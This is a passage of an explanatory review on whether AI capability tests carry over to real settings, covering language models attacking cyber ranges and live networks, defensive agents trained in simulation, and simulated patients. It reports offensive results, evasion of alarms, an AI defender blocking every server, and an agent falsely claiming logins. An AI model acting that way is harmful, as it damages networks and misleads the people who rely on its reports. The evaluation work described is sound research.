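The mistake in the range's router affects the result most directly. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected ones inside. The mistake let them skip that stage, although they still had no login details. AISI's review of the range had not caught the mistake. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning the test begins as if an intruder already had a foothold.

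The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began with a foothold, so the mistake mainly removed something that Zero Energy was meant to add. The results are still good evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside, but they don't show that the models could have got through the outer layer. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed.

Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system investigated what it found. A median run of 15 or 43 hours would have given a security team plenty of time to notice an intruder, but the test can't show whether a team would have.

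Some conditions may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, which AISI had normally allowed in its cyber tests, including a July 2026 test in which agents acted against people outside it. The network also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines to exploit. AISI acknowledges that most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage their accounts, so a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. It regards the results as a minimum for the models' abilities, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

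These conditions don't cancel out, and nobody knows how much each one changed the success rate, so the 12 out of 12 result is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a real company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. "Hardened" means that defences have been strengthened, but not to any particular standard.

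Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, reports a different result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* for targets that it also calls hardened. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in Irregular's simulated network attacks but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Both findings can be true if Irregular's targets were harder than Zero Energy, or hard in a different way.

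The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI uses the word to define Critical, the most dangerous level of cyber ability in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits that description fairly well if a hardened target only needs strong technical protections, but less well if it must also have people watching it. OpenAI has placed both Astra models at the Critical level.

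### Solved on first use

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved through 2026. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian. AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during the year, but the models still improved faster than it predicted. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out about five months later.

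A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Zero Energy was saturated as soon as AISI published its results. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically consistent with any true success rate above about 74 per cent, so the test will give little information about a stronger model. It also gives little information about weaker models, because a run counted as a success only if the model supplied the correct hash. A model that came close would score the same as one that made no progress.

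Leaving out the planted route made Zero Energy more realistic, but it also meant AISI could not measure partial progress. When designers know the route, they can divide it into steps and give partial credit, as AISI did in The Last Ones. The average score on that range rose gradually over eighteen months, which gave some warning that a complete attack was getting closer. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero for a model released in July to 100 per cent for one released in September.

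Ranges also take so long to build that models can improve substantially in the meantime. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would roughly double in the five months needed to build another range like Zero Energy, and the models released that spring were ahead of the trend. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond what current models can do, at a level of difficulty they can't test on any model they have. Running the finished test is cheap by comparison, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

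When models always succeed, testers can still compare their speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy and cost less than half as much, which matters if an attacker wants to attack many companies at once. Testers could also distinguish the models by tightening the token budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably fail more than half its runs, since its median run used 73.1 million. AISI limits tokens this way on its shorter tasks to keep results comparable from year to year, and accepts that the scores then understate what the models can do.

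AISI also plans to make Zero Energy harder instead of replacing it. The next version will separate the parts of the network more strictly and test models starting both outside and inside the network. If a model fails from outside and succeeds from inside, AISI will know that the outer defences stopped it.

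## Do cyber-range results hold on defended and real networks?

A cyber range differs from a working company's network in many ways at once. Some of the differences make a model's score too high as a guide to what an attacker could do with it, and others make the score too low:

| Feature of the test | The score is probably |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the attack | too high |
| The model loses nothing by setting off alarms | too high |
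| Designers planted weaknesses that lead to the goal | too high |
| Few machines are irrelevant to the attack | too high |
| The token budget is limited | too low |
| The scaffold is plain and the tools are standard | too low |
| No human expert helps when the model gets stuck | too low |
| There are no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines | too low |

Most of these effects are hard to measure, but the number of irrelevant machines is easy to vary. *RangeFactory* (2026) placed each of 287 attack routes in four networks with different numbers of surrounding machines. All four models it tested had success rates 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points lower in the largest networks than in those with no extra machines. They also spent far more effort exploring irrelevant machines. Each run was limited to one hour, so the drop might be smaller for an attacker with more time.

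### What a success or a failure proves

Suppose a range is easier to attack than a particular real network in every respect. Then, apart from chance:

measured success rate ≤ best possible success rate on the range

best possible success rate on the real network ≤ best possible success rate on the range

The measured rate is a minimum only for what the model could do on the range. A model that takes over the range in 60 per cent of runs might succeed against the real network almost every time or never. AISI's statement that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks therefore sets a minimum only for its performance on the range.

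Failure on a range can be more informative than success, because a model that can't take over an undefended network with planted weaknesses is unlikely to take over a defended one without them. But this holds only if the testers gave the model nearly everything a real attacker would have, and only for the model tested. One version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, for example, but the next succeeded.

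In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, report a similar reversal on hacking puzzles from an earlier RAND study. People in that study had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and some had a background in security, but they almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every puzzle in under an hour with models available in April 2026, without expert guidance and for less than $20 in total. The researchers changed both the models and the way of using them, so the comparison can't show which mattered more, but the earlier failures stopped being reassuring within a year.

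### Adding a defender

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. For example, a success rate of 40 per cent could mean a strong attacker against a good security team or a weak attacker against a poor one.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on several networks, first with no defender and then with an AI agent defending. The defending agent was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. It could read the security logs, change passwords, block connections and isolate machines. The researchers report that the attacker completed 41 to 100 per cent of its tasks without a defender, depending on the scenario, and 0 to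 55 per cent with one.

Their detailed results are more mixed:

| Network | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 against Opus 4.6, 11 against alias2-mini |
| Two organisations | 16 machines | 0 against either model |

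The headline figure of 55 per cent appears to be the 6 company machines lost to the attacker as a share of the 11 it took without a defender. The figure leaves out the weaker defences. Defending one machine out of 30 made almost no difference, and alias2-mini saved no machines on the company network. Four hours into that test, it locked itself out by disabling password logins without first setting up another way to log in.

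Some of the zeros also overstate how well the defenders did. On the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which in a working company would also have shut out staff and customers. The test counted only captured flags, so the defenders were not penalized for this.

On the two-organisation network, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender present. One defended run lasted less than seven hours and the other less than five. In the first undefended session, the attacker took only 3 machines in just over four hours. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, yet the attacker still made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the strong passwords and other protections already in place. The Opus 4.6 defender did detect and block the attacker, but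 the comparison doesn't establish how much it contributed to the result.

The company network gives better evidence that a defender matters. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 12 hours instead of 4 and gained full control of fewer machines, though it still took over the network's central accounts. The defender had changed the important passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the commands used to change the passwords, so the attacker logged in and read the new passwords there. The researchers ran this match-up only once, so another run could have ended differently.

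The defenders also had advantages. They knew the network's layout and administrator passwords, as a real security team usually would. On the company and two-organisation networks, they had half an hour to prepare before the attack began. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better at detecting attacks than they are.

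The researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Six of the nine work for Alias Robotics, which alias2-mini is named after. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber exercises and supplied both the company network and the two-organisation network. A finding that ordinary ranges are becoming too easy could help sell a new kind of range. The two networks from CYBER RANGES are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

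Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult because better models will improve both attack and defence. But if both improve together, an AI attacker's score may stay the same while the attacker becomes more dangerous to companies with older defences. Testers who want to track the attacker's progress would therefore need to keep at least one defender unchanged.

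### Noisy attackers

Avoiding detection is a separate skill from breaking in, and models may not improve at both together. In Irregular's tests of short, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 94 and 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did much better than Sol on longer attacks and on real software. A range that doesn't penalise detectable activity would record the progress in attacking but not the lack of progress on evasion.

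*AgentCyberRange* tested agents on eight networks, some of which had antivirus software, decoy services to expose intruders, or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could rewrite it and get back in. But they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The networks also differ in layout, so comparing scores across them can't show how much the defences mattered.

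Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* adds simulated employees whom the attacker can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent on these scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tools therefore don't always stop a strong model, though Irregular accepts that a simulation cannot fully reproduce the defences and people of a working company.

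### Real software

Testers can also keep the target isolated but use software that people run in practice. FrontierCyber, another set of tests from Irregular, has 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products, including phones, with no planted flaws or prepared attack routes. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one of its successes, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server.

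These results support the ranges on an important point, because they show that models can find weaknesses that nobody planted. The two models also ranked in the same order as in Zero Energy, although with only two models that would happen half the time by chance. But each challenge has a specific objective on a particular product, so the results are weaker evidence of whether models can take over a whole network. In one web browser test, Irregular also switched off a protection that an attacker would ordinarily need a second flaw to get past.

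Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" ones and only 30 per cent of the "medium" ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". As on Zero Energy, a model may have failed only because there was no way in. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, which made both models.

*AgentCyberRange* also tests agents on 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws: 18 previously undisclosed, 56 already public and 36 added by the researchers. GPT-5.5 exploited 16 per cent of them on average, and 33 per cent when the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each contained. It found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six away.

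The agents had similar trouble searching the internal networks, where 113 of the 156 machines were not on any attack route. They wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. A range with a planted route and few irrelevant machines removes much of this work. *AgentCyberRange* also limited each task to two hours, which may have lowered the scores.

### Copies of live systems and real code

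AISI's test on its own research platform, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, came closer to a real attack. The agents worked on a staging copy with the same defences as the live system but no real data or active users. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a route that required five separate steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

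This supports the range results more directly than a single flaw would, because the model had to combine several steps on a system that wasn't built as a puzzle. But the test covered only one organisation's cloud, and the attacker started inside. A basic commercial alerting system missed the autonomous agents entirely, while a more advanced one flagged some of their behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. This suggests that noisy activity doesn't always expose an attacker, but it doesn't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack in time.

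In a larger exercise, teams from nine government organisations used models to search their public code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, including critical weaknesses, although other protections already covered some of them. The teams reviewed real code but did not attack a network, and human experts checked the results. The Centre found many leading models did about equally well when the teams organised the work properly, so large differences between models on a cyber range may matter less for this kind of work.

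### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested how well AI agents and ten professionals found weaknesses in a live university network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each finding by severity and technical difficulty. The best agent used ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built to run several agents in parallel. It submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. That version used several models and cost about $59 an hour. A version that used only GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour and outscored five of the professionals.

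The study also shows that puzzle scores can be poor predictors of results on a live network. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the capture-the-flag puzzles in Cybench with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and only 19.4 with CyAgent. Swapping GPT-5 for Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent lowered the puzzle score to 35 per cent but raised the live score to 23.6 points. There were few runs, so the reversal between models could be chance, but the gap between scaffolds is large. One likely reason for the gap is that CyAgent stopped in less than two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for the full ten hours that counted, an ability that short puzzles hardly test.

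The live network also contained obstacles and openings that a range designer might not think to include. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool, but ARTEMIS missed the flaw because it struggled with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its outdated web page.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. It claimed to have logged in to some systems that had only sent it back to the login page. A range can catch such mistakes by requiring a flag, but on a live network somebody has to check each claim. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes scoring 18 models by the actions that could be verified in the target network's logs.

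The university network was live but not defended as usual, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The agents and professionals all had student accounts, and a researcher watched the agents and could stop them. Their task was to find weaknesses, not take over the network. ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further into the network. The study is therefore evidence that agents can find and exploit flaws in real networks, but only weak evidence that they could complete a long attack like The Last Ones. The study used models from 2025, so newer ones could probably do more than it shows.

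Lin and colleagues suggest building working replicas of such environments, so that researchers can repeat the tests over longer periods. Researchers could also use the replicas to measure the sim-to-real gap.

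## Do defensive agents trained in simulation work on real machines?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested language models as defenders, but most research on automated network defence uses a much smaller neural network. It starts with no knowledge of computers and learns a single task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Early in training it would shut down machines almost at random, so researchers train it in a simulator and then have to find out whether it can defend machines that run real software.

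### Defence as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of security alerts. It chooses an action, such as disconnecting a machine, and then receives a reward, which is a number. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come:

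return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only alerts and similar evidence, not the true state of every machine. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

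Everything except the defender is part of the environment, including the attacker and the staff. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rewards of −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring a machine, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. From these rewards, the agent learns how much disruption to accept to remove an intruder.

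Many researchers train and compare defenders in CybORG, a simulator built for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. In CAGE 2, the version they use most, the defender loses points at every step for each machine on which the attacker has privileged access, with larger penalties for more valuable machines. The attackers follow fixed rules, as *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains. One, B-line, already knows the network's layout, while another, Meander, has to search it part by part. CAGE 4 has a larger company network and five cooperating defenders, and each episode (one complete run of the task) lasts up to 500 steps.

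A good CAGE score shows that an agent can protect the simulated network from the attackers it faced. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested what it describes as the strongest published defender for CAGE 4 against a new attacker that combined a language model with reinforcement learning. The attacker broke into at least one machine in each of the 200 episodes.

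CAGE agents are also hard to check on real software. Shaikh and colleagues describe CybORG as having an emulation mode, but *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) reports that CybORG's developers never published the emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped work on it.

### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Hicks and colleagues based their paper on a November 2025 workshop where 25 specialists from universities, industry and government discussed what makes a good training environment. They divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn activity on the network into observations, actions and rewards. Training on a company's live network, with its own staff and real intruders, would remove the virtualisation gap but leave the modelling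 gap.

The virtualisation gap covers the network, its machines and the people who use or attack them. Simplified machines can be too predictable. In Janisch and colleagues' simulator, for example, an attack always works if the target runs the vulnerable program, but the same attack sometimes failed on their virtual machines for no obvious reason. A defender trained against only one predictable attacker may fail against a different one, and a defender trained without ordinary users may learn to stop intruders by blocking everybody's traffic.

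The modelling gap has four parts, the first of which is the order and timing of events. Many simulators let the attacker and defender take turns, so the defender can always respond before the attacker's next move. On a real network, isolating a machine may take minutes, and the attacker keeps working in the meantime. The length of a step also changes how much weight the agent gives to later damage. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each step lasts 30 seconds, damage an hour away counts for 30 per cent of its full value. With five-minute steps, it counts for 89 per cent.

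A simulator can give a defensive agent information that no real sensor could supply. The workshop's participants called these "magic" observations. For example, the simulator can give the agent a list of the machines the attacker controls. A security team has to infer this from logs and alerts, so an agent that depends on the list can't do its job on a real network. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and leave out information that a human operator would have.

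Simulated actions may have no direct equivalent on a real machine. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* that simulators often give an attacker a single action called "network discovery", while a real attacker may have to choose among more than ten techniques that work under different conditions. An agent trained in such a simulator can learn when to select "network discovery" but not which technique to use.

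A reward function can penalize very different events equally. If the penalty for restoring a busy server is the same as for restoring an employee's laptop, the agent has no incentive to be more careful about taking down the server. Its score may then rise while the company loses money.

### A test on 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive agents trained in a simulator on Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The team, mostly from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used a network of 37 virtual machines, most of them running Windows. The earlier studies they found that tested such agents on emulated networks all used fewer than ten machines.

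An automated attacker called Lore had two hours for each attack, about as long as it needed to reach its goals without opposition. In its guided setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll machine. In its exploratory setting, it chose machines more randomly and could use more kinds of attack. In some episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other people's machines.

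Every 30 seconds, a program collected new alerts from the monitoring system and translated them into the attack steps used in the simulator. The defender could wait, shut down one machine, or cut one machine off from the other parts of the network. It could not undo a shutdown or a disconnection.

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator in which the agents trained. The simulator represents an attack as a graph of steps, in which completing one step makes others possible, and the researchers based its model of the network on data from Crate. Training took 2 million steps, which would have taken almost two years on the range. The researchers varied the attacker, its starting point and the network's layout. The agents saw only each machine's type and connections, not its name, so they could handle added or removed machines without retraining. Removing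 up to three machines before a test did not significantly change their scores, although none of the three was on the guided attacker's route.

One agent trained with perfect information about the attack steps that had taken place. Another trained with noisy information, in which each attack step had a 1 per cent chance of producing a false alarm or of going unnoticed. The researchers compared these agents with a simple rule that responded to every alert and with a defender that did nothing. Five people with experience of analysing logs also did the task, using a monitoring dashboard and a web form. The results cover 134 episodes.

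### What an attack costs, and what a defence costs

For each machine, an outside party had rated the importance of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) from 1 to 5. Confidentiality means keeping data secret, integrity means keeping it unaltered, and availability means keeping the machine usable. At each step:

cost = sum of (*C* + *I*) for machines the attacker controls + sum of *A* for machines shut down + half the sum of *A* for machines cut off

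The researchers add up the costs over the episode and report the total as a negative return, so scores closer to zero are better.

An office computer has ratings of 2, 5 and 5. It therefore costs 7 points per step in the attacker's hands, 5 points when shut down and 2.5 when cut off. Suppose the defender has to decide whether to shut it down for the rest of the episode. This saves 2 points per step if the attacker would otherwise have taken the computer, and wastes 5 if not. If *p* is the probability that the attacker would have taken it, shutting it down pays only if

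7*p* > 5

or *p* is above 71 per cent. Cutting it off pays above 36 per cent, provided this actually keeps the attacker out. Both thresholds would be lower if the attacker could use the computer to reach other machines.

These are the average returns with simulated staff present, and the part of each that came from the defender's own actions:

| Defender | Guided attacker | Part from defence | Exploratory attacker | Part from defence |
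|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | 0 | −10,875 | 0 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −815 | −2,875 | −1,069 |
| Agent trained with noise | −5,812 | −4,157 | −8,597 | −5,565 |
| Rule that answers every alert | −9,525 | −8,046 | −12,157 | −10,107 |
| Agent trained without noise | −13,205 | −11,770 | −14,270 | −12,456 |

Every active defender reduced the damage from the attack. The agent trained without noise halved the guided attacker's damage, from 2,883 to 1,435 points, but disabled so many machines that its total penalty was more than four times that of doing nothing.

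Doing nothing scored well against the guided attacker because that attacker took few valuable machines and the ratings penalised downtime heavily. This does not justify ignoring an intruder in a company's payroll system, because the cost function bases the harm of an attack on how long the attacker controls a machine, and stolen salary records stay stolen after the attacker has left. In the episodes with staff, attack costs would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the noise-trained agent to match doing nothing. Nyberg and colleagues give the necessary increase as roughly 30 per cent, but that figure fits only the episodes without staff.

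Against the exploratory attacker, the noise-trained agent scored better than doing nothing, both with staff (−8,597 versus −10,875) and without (−7,779 versus −11,020). Its results varied widely because it sometimes let the attacker into the part of the network with the office computers. Each agent had only about 30 episodes, or seven or eight for each combination of attacker and staff, so chance could explain the gap with staff, but the similar gap without staff makes that less likely.

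Only three people faced the guided attacker, with returns of −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, which is too few to tell whether people do better or worse than no defender in that setting. The two who faced the exploratory attacker had returns of −2,617 and −3,133, far better than any agent's average. People had the lowest defence costs because they were best at ignoring false alarms.

### Why false alarms were so expensive

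Without simulated staff, the noise-trained agent scored −3,214 against the guided attacker, which was 310 points worse than doing nothing, compared with 2,929 points worse when staff were present. The staff's harmless activity therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of this agent's shortfall, and about two-thirds of the shortfall for the agent trained without noise.

Nyberg and colleagues measured the false alarms by running the network with no attacker or defender and counting every attack step that their program reported. On average, the program falsely reported each possible attack step 3.3 per cent of the time with staff present and 1.7 per cent without them. A two-hour episode has 240 time steps, so these rates mean about eight false reports of each attack step per episode with staff and four without. Windows security software and the mail server caused some of the alarms that remained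 without staff.

A single mistake could lose many points because the defender couldn't reverse it. Shutting down an office computer at the start of an episode loses 5 × 240 = 1,200 points, about two-fifths of the total lost by ignoring the guided attacker. The real attacker may also have gained time while a defender dealt with false alarms, since some agents lost more points to attacks when staff were present.

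The translation of alerts into attack steps was partly responsible. The researchers sorted the alerts by hand after a week of activity by Lore and the simulated staff, and counted most of them as signs of attack, whatever their cause. This reduced the risk of missing an attack but produced more false alarms. A better translation might have helped the agents as much as better training, without any change to the simulated network. The translation might also need redoing for another attacker, because the researchers sorted the alerts after seeing which ones Lore set off.

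Staff mattered much less when the attacker was exploratory, adding 5 to 14 per cent to the agents' costs. That attacker scanned the office computers and set off alerts there even when it could not take them over, so the agents were already disabling machines unnecessarily.

### How a little noise helped

In the simulator without noise, an alert always meant a real attack, so the agent had no reason to wait for a second alert. It also learnt to act on alerts from connected machines, which made it even more aggressive than the simple rule. The agent trained with noise was sometimes penalised for responding to a false alert. On the range, it waited in 94 per cent of steps, compared with 85 per cent for the agent trained without noise.

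An invented example shows why this caution helps. Suppose an office computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being under attack, an attack sets off an alert 99 per cent of the time, and harmless activity sets one off 1 per cent of the time. The probability of an attack is only 9 per cent after one alert but 91 per cent after two independent alerts, which is enough to justify shutting the computer down under the scoring above.

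But if harmless activity sets off alerts 3.3 per cent of the time, the probability after two alerts is only 47 per cent, and the defender should wait for a third. An agent used to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would act too soon. This may partly explain why the noise-trained agent still disabled too many machines. The trained agents don't do this calculation explicitly, and real alerts often aren't independent, since one remote login can set off several. The experiment tried only one level of noise, so it can't show whether 3 per cent would have worked better.

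The experiment also appears to have used only one trained agent of each kind. Agents trained in the same way can perform differently by chance, and Hicks and colleagues recommend repeating the training several times. Even so, the noise-trained agent's lead was large in all four combinations of attacker and staff. Adding noise addresses the modelling gap, because it makes the observations less reliable without changing the simulated network. The experiment shows that noise helped, but not how much performance either agent lost in the transfer, because Nyberg and colleagues don't report the agents' returns in the simulator alongside those on the range.

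### What went wrong on the range

Nyberg and colleagues also list technical problems, several of which would be hard to discover in a simulator. The first version of their command for isolating a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. They had planned to let defenders delete compromised accounts, but the attacker usually took over the main administrator account, and deleting that broke the machine. The simulated staff could at first switch machines on, which undid the defender's work, so the researchers removed this ability.

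Commands also sometimes failed, for example because the monitoring system's queue was full. The researchers' program treated every command as successful and removed the machine from the defender's records, so the agent had little chance to notice the failure and try again.

Two mistakes remained throughout the evaluation. The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so the defender could neither see nor disable it. The attacker could therefore always continue scanning from that machine on the range, whereas in the simulator a defender could shut it out completely. The alert translation also missed every instance of one attack step, in which the attacker connected to other parts of the network. The noise-trained agent had trained with only a 1 per cent chance of missing a step.

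Another fault made the defenders look better than they were. For several rounds Lore was not working properly, and the researchers thought the agents were stopping it. They discovered the fault only when the defender that took no action performed very well. From then on, they began each day by checking that Lore could succeed unopposed.

### Other transfers from simulator to emulator

Several projects have moved attacking agents from a simulator to virtual machines, which can be easier than moving defensive agents because an attacker doesn't have to keep a business running. Janisch and colleagues trained an attacker in simulation, then ran it on an emulated network of 10 virtual machines, where it recovered a file of sensitive data in 17 steps. Connections and attacks sometimes failed, which had never happened in the simulator. The agent usually tried again, because a failed attack left its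 observation unchanged and its policy therefore chose the same action. The result is a useful check that the simulator's actions correspond to real ones, but a single run can't give a success rate, and there was no defender to notice the repeated attempts.

Li and colleagues, most of them at Canada's defence research agency, built their simulator automatically from recordings of an emulated network. For each action *a* that the attacker took after seeing observation *o*, they counted how often each new observation *o*′ followed:

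P(*o*′ after *a* in *o*) = times *o*′ followed ÷ times the attacker took *a* in *o*

If an attempt to steal a password had worked in 7 of 10 recorded cases, it worked 70 per cent of the time in the simulator. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator, because they rarely reached the later stages of an attack. The researchers therefore trained an attacker briefly on the emulated network, built a simulator from the recordings, trained another attacker in the simulator, and used that attacker to collect better recordings on the emulated network. The final agent took the best available route in all 50 test runs on the emulated network.

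The perfect result applies only to the network that supplied the recordings, and again nobody was defending it. The method may also be harder to apply to defenders. When the simulator has no record of what an action does, it usually assumes that nothing changes. This is reasonable for an attacker, whose untried action would probably have failed, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is often wrong for a defender. For example, shutting down a server changes the network even if the recordings don't include that action.

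Saika and colleagues, whose attackers succeeded much less often after moving between two simulators, also made a limited comparison with an emulated network. They compared how often the transferred agents and an agent on the emulated network used each type of action. The proportions were somewhat more alike when the researchers had translated the observations and actions for the new environment. But two attackers can scan and exploit machines equally often and still have very different success rates if one chooses the wrong targets. The researchers leave full tests on the emulated network to future work.

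The British defence laboratory Dstl's research programme trained defensive agents in a simulator called PrimAITE and transferred them to PalisAIDE, a test environment that includes physical hardware as well as virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues say that a 2025 account by Short reported some success, but only after considerable engineering effort. They give no scores, so the result can't be compared with the Swedish one.

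A defender can also be trained without a separate simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes one that collects experience on an emulated network and does most of its learning inside its own model of that network. This defender doesn't have to transfer from a simulator to an emulator, but it would still have to transfer from the emulator to a working company's network. The paper calls its test environment an "operational network", but defines this as an emulated network with real software and simulated users. None of these projects reports putting a trained defender in charge of a live network, where staff can turn their machines back on if the defender shuts them down.

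## How well do simulated patients stand in for real ones?

An attack on a virtual machine can have real technical effects, but a language model that plays a patient has no illness. Everything it says about its symptoms is either taken from a written case or made up. AMIE's developers used actors for their main test, but many newer tests use a language model, which can go through thousands of consultations at little cost.

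### How a language model plays a patient

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that act as general practitioners (GPs). It uses the records of 2,428 real visits. For each visit, a language model separated what the patient would know, such as symptoms and past illnesses, from what only an examination or a test would reveal. The researchers removed the diagnosis and treatment so that the simulated patient couldn't give them away.

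Each patient also has a persona with four settings: personality (such as impatient, overanxious or distrustful), command of the language, memory for their own medical history, and degree of confusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the patient. The AI system under test has ten turns to ask questions, examine the patient and order tests. It must then either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist.

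Test results come from the original patient's record rather than from the simulated patient. If the AI orders a scan that isn't in the record, it is told that the result is unavailable, because an invented result could mislead it. This avoids false results but makes the evaluation depend on what the original doctor did, so an AI that orders a sensible test the doctor never thought of gets no information from it. The AI also sees a list of the examinations and tests available for each case, which a GP with a new patient wouldn't have and which hints at what the original doctor suspected.

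The model playing the patient also needs rules about what to disclose. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) describes a Google method for training medical AI on simulated patients. In one case, a 33-year-old woman called Wendi has swollen lips because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started taking two weeks earlier. She must say only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its exact name or class. Under other rules, patients must answer only the first question when asked several at once and keep their replies under about 50 words.

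The model playing the patient doesn't always follow its instructions. In the published consultation, the AI doctor asks Wendi for the drug's name and how long she has taken it, and she answers both questions. Later, asked whether she smokes, drinks alcohol or uses drugs, she replies, "No, nothing else", although her case describes her as a social drinker. The AI doctor still reaches the right diagnosis, but a mistake like the second could ruin a case in which alcohol was the cause.

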